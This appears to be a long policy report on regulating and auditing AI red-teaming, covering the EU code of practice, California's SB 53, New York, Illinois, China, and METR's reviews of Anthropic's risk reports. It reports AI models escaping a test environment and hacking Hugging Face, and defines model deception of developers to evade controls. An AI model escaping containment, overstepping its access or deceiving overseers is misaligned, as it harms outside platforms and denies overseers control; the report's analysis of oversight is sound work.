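Random selection prevents a company from choosing only flattering examples, but five examples are too few to confirm that attacks rarely succeed. If 1 per cent of attacks succeed, five random attempts will include a success only about 5 per cent of the time. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and it should whenever a release depends on failures being rare.

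The reasons for proceeding may be the most useful part. They should come close to answering Mowshowitz's question about what score would have reversed the decision on Mythos 5.2. The public may never read the answer, though, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The AI Office doesn't approve a model in advance. The report is due when the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it immediately provides an interim version. It must then update the report when something important changes, and usually at least every six months for its most capable models. If an official finds a serious gap in the testing, people will therefore often already be using the model.

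### Outside evaluators and two exemptions

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test the model. "Independent" means that the evaluators do not depend on the company financially, operationally or through management, and that the company does not control their conclusions. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk and be able to keep information secure. The company must give them adequate time, access and computing power, and it may not store or analyse their test data without permission.

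The first exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially increase the risk. It must also have no other known difference that would materially increase the risk. This spares a company from paying for a full outside test of every minor update. But a model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if outside evaluators never tested it, provided that the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

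The other exemption applies when a company searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of an adequate search. The company must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators may really be scarce, because few people can judge both a weapon protocol and a language model. However, the company also sets the fee, the contract terms and the launch date, any of which could put evaluators off. It must justify either exemption in the Model Report, so the AI Office could ask who applied and why they declined.

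The code also gives researchers some of the protection that Longpre and colleagues had proposed as a safe harbour. Once a model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They may not sue evaluators or suspend their accounts for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow basic rules. They also may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days, whereas Anthropic's bug-bounty policy sets no deadline. The protection covers only evaluators whom the company has accepted under its published criteria, so the code does not stop a company from suing or suspending someone who tests its chatbot uninvited.

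### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not signed.

A company that hasn't signed the code must still obey Article 55 and show by other means that it does. Samwald and colleagues state in the code's objectives that signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance. In practice, though, officials already know what evidence to expect from a signatory, while with Meta they would first have to decide whether its alternative was good enough.

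### California's SB 53

California took a lighter approach with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, legislators dropped several of its most controversial provisions, including annual independent audits and a compulsory "kill switch", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

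The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

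Every covered developer must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, with basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the involvement of third parties, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains.

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks but doesn't mandate any particular test. If a framework promises two weeks of outside red-teaming before each release, the developer has to arrange it. A framework that promises only "appropriate testing" is much harder to violate. Developers must also describe third-party involvement, but a company that involved no third parties can comply by saying so.

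The state receives some information that the public doesn't. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts both kinds of report from public-records requests.

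Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Every company the law classifies as large earns more than that in a day, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish certain employees for telling the authorities, or a manager able to act, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Late amendments narrowed the group the law protects, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that managers had hidden a red-team finding might not qualify.

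### An attack that the law did not reach

In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not cover the incident, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The likely reason is the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, this includes:

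- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its own developer to evade controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

A break-in that injures nobody and costs another company less than $1 billion meets none of these conditions, unless the model also deceived OpenAI in the way described. By contrast, signatories to the EU code must report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

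California could still investigate, and Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal inquiry in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). But officials can only use a subpoena to investigate an incident they already know about, and mandatory reporting is meant to tell them about incidents they would otherwise miss. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

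On 18 November the governor's office recommended changing the law so that the state sets baseline safety standards, instead of leaving them to companies, and requires independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) justifies these changes by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms.

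Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) says one of them, AB 1, would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been", although he expects its technical faults to need fixing. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported a proposal to place independent auditors inside the leading developers.

### Trusting companies and verifying their claims

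SB 53 responds to an "evidence dilemma" facing legislators. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence in the meantime. Companies understand the technology best, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims.

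The guide identifies several decisions that California has to make early, such as which companies to cover, how much detail a framework needs, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. A coverage threshold based on computing power becomes less useful as developers learn to train capable models with less of it. *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Frameworks need enough detail for officials to check, but describing every safeguard could help attackers.

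So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. The law firm Akerman argues that neither California nor New York has a clear way to check whether a developer follows its own framework. Officials can compare a company's public documents, but SB 53 gives them no routine power to test a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without independent verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That concern is reasonable, since it is hard to tell from a summary of a red-team exercise whether the summary is honest.

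Carnegie agrees that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Two contributors to the guide have since moved, one to Anthropic and the other to the state office that receives the incident reports.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text has the same 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds as California's law and requires similar frameworks and transparency reports. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A system card that contains the required information can serve as the transparency report, so companies like Anthropic may need to change little.

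New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law mainly in the state's role. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can write rules, which could make the law stricter without a new vote. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations, and a developer that fails to file a disclosure statement can owe $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The RAISE Act lacks California's whistleblower protection.

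Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains. The auditor reports whether the company complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, assesses the company's internal controls and recommends improvements. The company must give the auditor all the necessary material.

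The state sees less than the auditor does, because the developer may redact the report to protect matters such as trade secrets and security before sending it to the attorney general and the emergency management agency and publishing a redacted copy with a summary. The law does not explicitly give officials a right to the full report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. By contrast, the AI Office in Brussels receives Model Reports with only the redactions that national security laws require.

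An Illinois auditor also doesn't have to attack the model, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. One bill in the New York State Senate would have a third party check each year whether a developer followed its framework, where the framework was too vague to judge, and whether the developer's redactions complied with the law. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), another New York bill, would set minimum standards for the frameworks. Illinois would get more from its audits if it adopted similar rules.

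Illinois otherwise tends to choose the stricter option. It combines New York's 72-hour deadline and higher penalties with California's whistleblower protection, and adds further internal reporting duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Because developers publish the same documents for everyone, these three states may set the pattern for the country while federal testing remains voluntary.

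### China, South Korea and Australia

China comes closest to requiring developers to pass a test with a set pass mark. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers can run the assessment themselves or hire a third party.

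TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, sets numerical requirements for testing. A provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from discrimination and privacy to content that threatens the political system. The provider must draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it should answer. A national standard based on the document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

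The limit on unnecessary refusals stops a model from passing by refusing everything. But a model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still meet the main standard, and that pass mark would be far too lenient for the most dangerous subjects. The exam is also closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming. Much of it enforces censorship, so a democratic government could copy only its format.

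South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires operators of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, to monitor safety incidents, and to send the results to the science ministry. The article doesn't mention red-teaming or outside evaluators. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, combined with other criteria. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, about $20,000. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

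Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails in September 2024 for AI in high-risk settings and for advanced general-purpose models. Developers would have had to test a model before deployment, monitor it afterwards and keep records for outsiders to check. A conformity assessment by the company, a third party or a public body would have shown whether they complied. The proposal left the legal form and the penalties open. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws and a new AI safety institute instead of these guardrails.

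### The laws compared

| | Is testing mandatory? | Who may do it? | Who sees the results? | What happens on failure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Yes, including adversarial testing | The developer. Signatories to the code also need independent evaluators, with two exemptions | The AI Office sees the full report, and the public may see a summary | Signatories must withhold or restrict the model until the risk is acceptable. The Commission can order its withdrawal and fine the company up to 3% of turnover |
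| California | No set test, but large developers must follow their own frameworks | Anyone the developer chooses | The public sees summaries, and the state also receives confidential ones on internal use | The framework determines what happens to the model. Breaking it can cost up to $1 million |
| New York, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California, but up to $3 million for repeated violations |
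| Illinois, from 2027 | As in California, with an annual audit of compliance from 2028 | The developer chooses the testers and hires an independent auditor | The public and the state see summaries and a redacted audit | As in New York |
| China | Yes, for public services that could influence opinion | The provider or a third party it hires | The regulator | The service may fail to complete its filing, and regulators can suspend it |
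| South Korea | Risk assessment is mandatory for the largest systems, with no set test | The operator | The science ministry | The ministry can order a correction and fine a company that ignores it |
| Australia, 2024 proposal | It would have been | The developer, a third party or a public body, for the conformity assessment | Whoever assessed the company | Not decided |

### Should the law prescribe the tests?

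A developer that writes its own rules can make them easy to follow, or change them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research three times between February and July 2026. It may have had good reasons each time, but a New York official would have little basis to object if the company published the new wording and a justification within 30 days. A rule that applied to every developer would prevent this, make companies' results easier to compare, and keep careful developers from losing time to competitors who test less.

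The argument for not prescribing test methods in law is that attacks change much faster than laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology. GAO's covert test supports this point. If the law had prescribed the ready-made prompts that failed in that test, all four companies could have described their products as tested. Developers can also train a model to pass a published test.

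Prescriptive rules are also harder for smaller companies to follow, because they may not be able to afford specialists in biology, hacking and persuasion. The EU code lets them give less detail and ask the AI Office for help. The American laws exempt companies below the revenue threshold from most duties, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

Both sides can cite the Hugging Face attack. California's precise definition of a critical safety incident did not cover this early and prominent case, which suggests that legislators are poor at predicting what will go wrong. But the same law let OpenAI choose its tests, and a model still escaped from one.

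Considering the parts of a test separately narrows the disagreement. The law should leave the choice of attacks to the testers, who have to respond to the model in front of them. It can safely prescribe the conditions: how much time and access testers get, how independent some of them must be, what they record, and who receives the full results. These conditions change slowly, and a company can't pass by memorising them. The EU code already does most of this, and it is a better model for other legislatures than a fixed list of questions or a duty to publish whatever policy the company likes.

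Setting a pass mark is harder. Among these laws, only China's rules set one, and it applies to the share of a model's answers that are acceptable, not to the chance of a catastrophe. Elsewhere, developers decide how much help a model can give with a weapon before it is too much, although they bear only a small part of the harm if they are wrong. A legislature could at least require developers to state, before testing begins, what result would stop a release, and to explain any later change to the regulator.

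## Making red-teaming auditable

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have to report whether large developers followed the state's rules on safety frameworks. If a developer commits to red-teaming in its framework, the auditor must assess attacks that other people made, perhaps months earlier, on a model that may have changed since. The auditor can assess the process (whether the testers followed their plan), the result (whether another team would get the same one) or the conclusion (whether the result justifies the company's decision), and a company that passes the first two checks can still fail the third.

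### Process, result and conclusion

Suppose the pharmacy's testers report that they made 300 tries, found no leak and consider the chatbot safe to launch.

An auditor checks the process by comparing the plan the testers wrote before the first attack with the log of what they did. This shows whether the testers attacked the right version, made all 300 tries and kept to the success rule. If the testers kept the minimum record described earlier, an accountant could do most of this work.

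Auditors usually read a sample. If 59 conversations chosen at random contain no grading mistake, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that mistakes affect less than about 5 per cent of the log. That may be good enough for invoices, but 5 per cent of 300 conversations is 15, and a single hidden leak would overturn the pharmacy's finding. A sample of 59 would include the conversation with the leak only about 20 per cent of the time. When testers claim that nothing happened, the auditor therefore has to regrade every conversation, at least with a second automated grader.

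To check the result, a second team has to attack the system again, using the same version, prompts, settings, grader and access. It should compare rates rather than individual replies, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If the first team found 6 leaks in 200 tries, the second could find anywhere from 1 to 15 in another 200 (0.5 to 7.5 per cent) without contradicting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Reproducing the result therefore means little when the test is this small. If each team made 2,000 tries and the first found a rate of 3 per cent, the range would narrow to between about 2 and 4 per cent.

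The pharmacy's conclusion fails even if the first two checks succeed, because 300 clean tries are consistent with a leak rate high enough that an attacker with 200 tries would probably succeed, as calculated earlier. To judge a conclusion, an auditor needs the threat model, the result that would have stopped the launch, and any findings the report left out. The audit team also needs somebody who knows enough about attacks to notice which ones the testers never tried. Two competent auditors may disagree, so each should state which attackers and which version their opinion covers.

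| What the auditor checks | Evidence needed | Opinion it can support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | A dated plan, the complete log and interviews with the testers | The testers followed the stated procedure, with any exceptions listed |
| Result | The preserved system, the prompts and the grader, with time to repeat the attacks | A second team got a rate consistent with the first |
| Conclusion | All of this, plus the release criterion, contrary evidence and internal objections | The evidence supports the company's claim about this version and these attackers |

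A customer who reads that a model has been "independently audited" will probably assume that the auditor checked the conclusion. But a company could use the same phrase after buying a process audit, which is much cheaper.

### What published evaluations leave out

Outsiders who want to judge an evaluation have to start with its published report. Staufer, Yang, Reuel and Casper (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard form to accompany such reports. They drew on earlier research, interviews and governance frameworks to choose six subjects that the form should cover:

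- who the auditors are, including their expertise and any conflicts of interest
- what the evaluation covered
- which methods the auditors used
- what access and resources they had
- what protected the process from interference, for example by the developer
- who reviewed the work, and how others can challenge it

Staufer and colleagues compared existing evaluation reports with this list and found that most omitted important context, commonly the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the kind of access they had to the model. Most of the regulations and frameworks in the study gave no guidance on reporting these things carefully. Leaving out the kind of access is particularly damaging because a refusal from the finished product supports a much weaker conclusion than a failure by a model without safeguards.

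The minimum test record lets another team repeat the work, while an audit card helps readers decide how far to trust the testers. A developer could still commission a weak test, but if it filled in the card honestly, readers would be able to see the weakness.

METR (2026) gave much of this context in its summary of a pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. The non-profit was unpaid and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary and approved the final text, and Anthropic could review and edit the draft. These details let readers see that the evaluation was mostly a review of the developer's evidence and that the developer had input on the wording.

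### Which standards an organisation can fail

Auditors also need criteria to judge against. In a document from ISO or its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks advice, and an auditor can fail an organisation only for not meeting a requirement.

The international standard on AI red-teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 (*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*), is still in preparation. It will cover terms, the choice of objectives and attacks, planning, execution and reporting. The project entered the work programme on 15 April 2025 at stage 20.00, the start of drafting. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as an approved work item assigned to a joint group from ISO/IEC's committees on AI and software engineering.

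Neither listing gives a publication date. If the project takes 36 months, ISO's longest regular schedule, it will finish around April 2028. A supplier who claims in 2026 to comply with TS 42119-7 is therefore citing a draft. According to its scope, the finished document will offer only "guidance", so an auditor could use it to ask better questions but could not fail anyone for ignoring it.

TS 42119-7 will follow the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards "as appropriate". Those standards describe testing at three levels. At the pharmacy, the organisational level would be a policy of attacking every chatbot before launch, the management level would be the plan for this test, and the dynamic level would be the 300 tries. The standards also specify what the test documents must contain.

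ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) contains requirements for applying the 29119 standards to AI. An auditor could already use it to check whether a red team planned and documented its work properly, but it refers readers to the unfinished Part 7 for guidance on red-teaming itself.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* may eventually give auditors more to enforce. It will include requirements for assessing the quality and safety of systems that turn text prompts into text, with red-teaming as one method. Singapore presented the proposal in April 2026, and a working group has prepared a draft, but Part 8 builds on Part 7 and is at the same early stage. It also would not fully cover a chatbot that reads photographs of prescriptions, because its scope is limited to text prompts.

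#### Certifying the management system

Companies can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, as Anthropic was in January 2025. The standard requires an organisation to assess its AI risks and act on them, and its controls include documented methods for verifying and validating AI systems. It doesn't require red-teaming by name. An organisation can also exclude a control if it justifies the exclusion in a "statement of applicability", which a customer should ask to see along with the certificate.

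A separate standard, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for how certifiers do these audits. A certifier may not advise its client on AI management or do the client's internal audits. Each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years, and with AI systems for at least one. The audit team must also understand AI risks, data quality and machine learning, but the competence rules don't require experience attacking models.

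ISO/IEC 42006 has a sensible procedure for confidential material. Before the audit, the client must tell the certifier what it won't show. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, the audit may not take place until the client arranges access. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise product labelling. The pharmacy could therefore hold a valid certificate and still sell a chatbot that leaks prescriptions.

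#### Europe and NIST

Under EN 304 223, a standard on AI security from the European standards body ETSI, developers must test a system for security before releasing it, and organisations that deploy it must test it before use. The standard recommends independent testers but does not require them. The pharmacy could therefore fail for skipping the test, but not for having the engineers who built the chatbot run it.

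CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write standards to support the AI Act, have been drafting prEN 18282, a cybersecurity standard for high-risk systems. If the European Commission formally recognises it, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act. CEN is also considering adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. The draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, went out for consultation in November 2025, with publication planned for January 2028.

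NIST offers advice in its risk management framework, the framework's supplement on generative AI, and a January 2025 draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models. A contract or law can make this advice binding, but it must add measurable conditions, because a requirement to "follow the NIST framework" would give an auditor almost no grounds for finding a violation.

| Document | Status | Can an organisation fail it? |
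| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, red-teaming | In preparation | No, it will only give guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, testing AI | Published in 2025 | Yes, on test processes and documents |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, text-generating systems | In preparation | Yes, if the planned requirements survive |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management | Published in 2023 | Yes, on how it manages AI |
| ISO/IEC 42006, certifiers | Published in 2025 | Yes, but the organisation that fails is the certifier |
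| ETSI EN 304 223, AI security | Published | Yes, on whether it tested, but not on the testers' independence |
| NIST framework and supplement | Published | No |

The requirements in the published standards all concern management, documentation or whether testing took place, and none sets a minimum quality for the attacks.

### How the EU supervises attacks on banks

European financial supervisors have had to decide what makes a simulated attack good enough. In 2018 the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks created TIBER-EU, a common method for hiring ethical hackers to attack financial institutions. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required institutions that supervisors select to undergo this kind of test, called threat-led penetration testing in the act, normally at least every three years.

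At a bank, a small control team organises the test and keeps it secret from the staff who defend the systems. The team proposes critical functions to attack, such as payments, and the supervising authority approves the scope. An outside intelligence firm then studies who would realistically attack this bank and how. The testers turn that research into scenarios and attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Afterwards, the testers go through the attacks with the defenders, and the bank writes a plan to fix what the testers found.

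The testers must meet conditions that an auditor can verify. Under the Commission's detailed rules of 2025, an external team needs a leader with at least five years' experience of such work and at least two other members with two years each. DORA requires testers to hold certification or follow a formal code of conduct, and to carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use external testers. Other institutions may use their own staff if the authority approves, but must use external testers for every third test.

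The authority assigns a test manager who follows the work from the beginning without taking part in the attack. At the end, the bank submits a summary of the findings, its repair plan and evidence that it followed the rules. The authority then issues an attestation that the test met the legal requirements, which lets supervisors in other countries accept the test without repeating it. The attestation covers only the testing process, so the bank would be wrong to advertise it as proof of security.

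#### What AI regulators could borrow

The most useful feature for AI is that the supervisor approves the scope before the test. A developer could still choose and pay its testers, but it couldn't drop an awkward question halfway through. Having one team describe the likely attackers and another imitate them would also help, because a red team has some incentive to choose attackers it knows how to imitate. AI regulators could copy the rules on insurance, the repair plan and the attestation with few changes. Keeping the test secret from the staff who monitor a model would help show whether they notice an attack, as GAO's covert test did to some extent.

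The experience rule would need adjusting. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so in December 2026 hardly anyone can show five years' experience attacking chatbots like it. A regulator could require fewer years of experience and add a practical examination.

Timing is a harder problem because AI models change faster than bank systems. A bank's payment system is usually still recognisable three years after a test, but Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A 12-week test of each would have taken up most of the time between releases. A regulator could require a full test once a year and whenever a model gains important new abilities, with a shorter test for each release.

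Banks also know more about their attackers, because investigators have studied many real thefts and intrusions, while there are few known cases of people using AI to make a biological weapon. The result of a bank test is also easier to judge. It depends on whether the testers reached the payment system, whereas deciding whether a laboratory protocol would work may take several specialists, who may disagree. The banking method therefore suits testing an attack on the pharmacy's database better than testing for dangerous knowledge, although supervisors can borrow its rules on independence for both.

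### METR's review of Anthropic

In 2026 METR, which had already evaluated several of Anthropic's models, examined how fast the company's AI research was accelerating. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, so this was not red-teaming. It is still a useful case because METR audited a developer's conclusion with access to evidence that the public could not see.

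METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR warned at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

In May 2026, METR published its review of the February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research (METR, 2026). METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. The report relied partly on a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In the terms used above, recounting the survey was a check on the result, and a process audit might have found nothing wrong. METR's *Updated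 Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

#### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold at a doubling of the earlier rate of AI progress. In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

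METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

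The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed a problem. But it left out the uncertainty that mattered most for judging whether the company had reached its threshold. METR could find the omission only because it read both versions.

#### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, alongside the review of the August report. An audit card for it would contain roughly the following, based on the accounts by Brinsa and in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026):

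| Subject | METR's assessment |
| --- | --- |
| Auditors | METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. One had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it |
| Scope | How fast Anthropic's models were improving, and how much of the acceleration came from AI. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety |
| Methods | Trends in benchmark scores, about 15 interviews, internal data and the team's judgement |
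| Access | Eleven weeks with internal records, including scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests |
| Integrity | No payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Review | A colleague without the conflict checked the work of the person who had received the job offer |

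Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to AI, but stressed that this judgement was very uncertain.

Part of the evidence is public. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was. A reader with only these numbers could reasonably think that the acceleration was much smaller than METR's central estimate.

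METR's confidence came partly from evidence that readers cannot examine. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR could tell readers where a redaction affected its findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It wrote that the public still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

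Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how to speed up AI research would help careless rivals as well as careful ones. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, and METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. A third party that does not need the company's goodwill could read the full text and report whether the redactions were justified. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full text. Congress could then act on the evidence, though few members could assess it without technical staff.

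Outsiders could still use the assessment. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of it and of Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed its threshold. Five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic accepted in the securities filing mentioned earlier that it had met the threshold. This shows that an outside review can put a disputed judgement on the public record while the decision still matters, although the sequence doesn't prove that METR changed the company's mind.

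#### Different terms each time

METR worked for Anthropic under three different sets of terms within about ten weeks. Anthropic could edit METR's September summary of Mythos 5.1. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, using only the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public facts, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

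Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their review before this announcement and did not have that access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. The company had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise in frontier models and must not hold shares in the company they assess. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them.

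### Who would accredit the auditors

The public seldom sees the working papers behind a company's financial audit. People rely on the auditor's opinion partly because auditors need a licence, can be sued for negligence, and in many countries must show their files to a regulator. An AI evaluator may face none of these checks, so readers of a redacted red-teaming report have to rely on the evaluator's reputation.

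One possible check is accreditation, in which a national body assesses whether a certifier or laboratory is competent for a particular kind of work. In Britain this body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), and each EU country has its own. An accreditation body can use ISO/IEC 42006 to assess a firm that certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001. These standards cover management systems, but there is no equivalent standard for judging whether a firm is good at attacking frontier models.

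The British government tried to develop the wider market for AI assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in Britain and valued the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024. It estimated that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI. Independent firms made up a relatively small part of the market. A larger market would not necessarily mean better assurance, since companies could spend billions on process audits without anyone repeating an attack.

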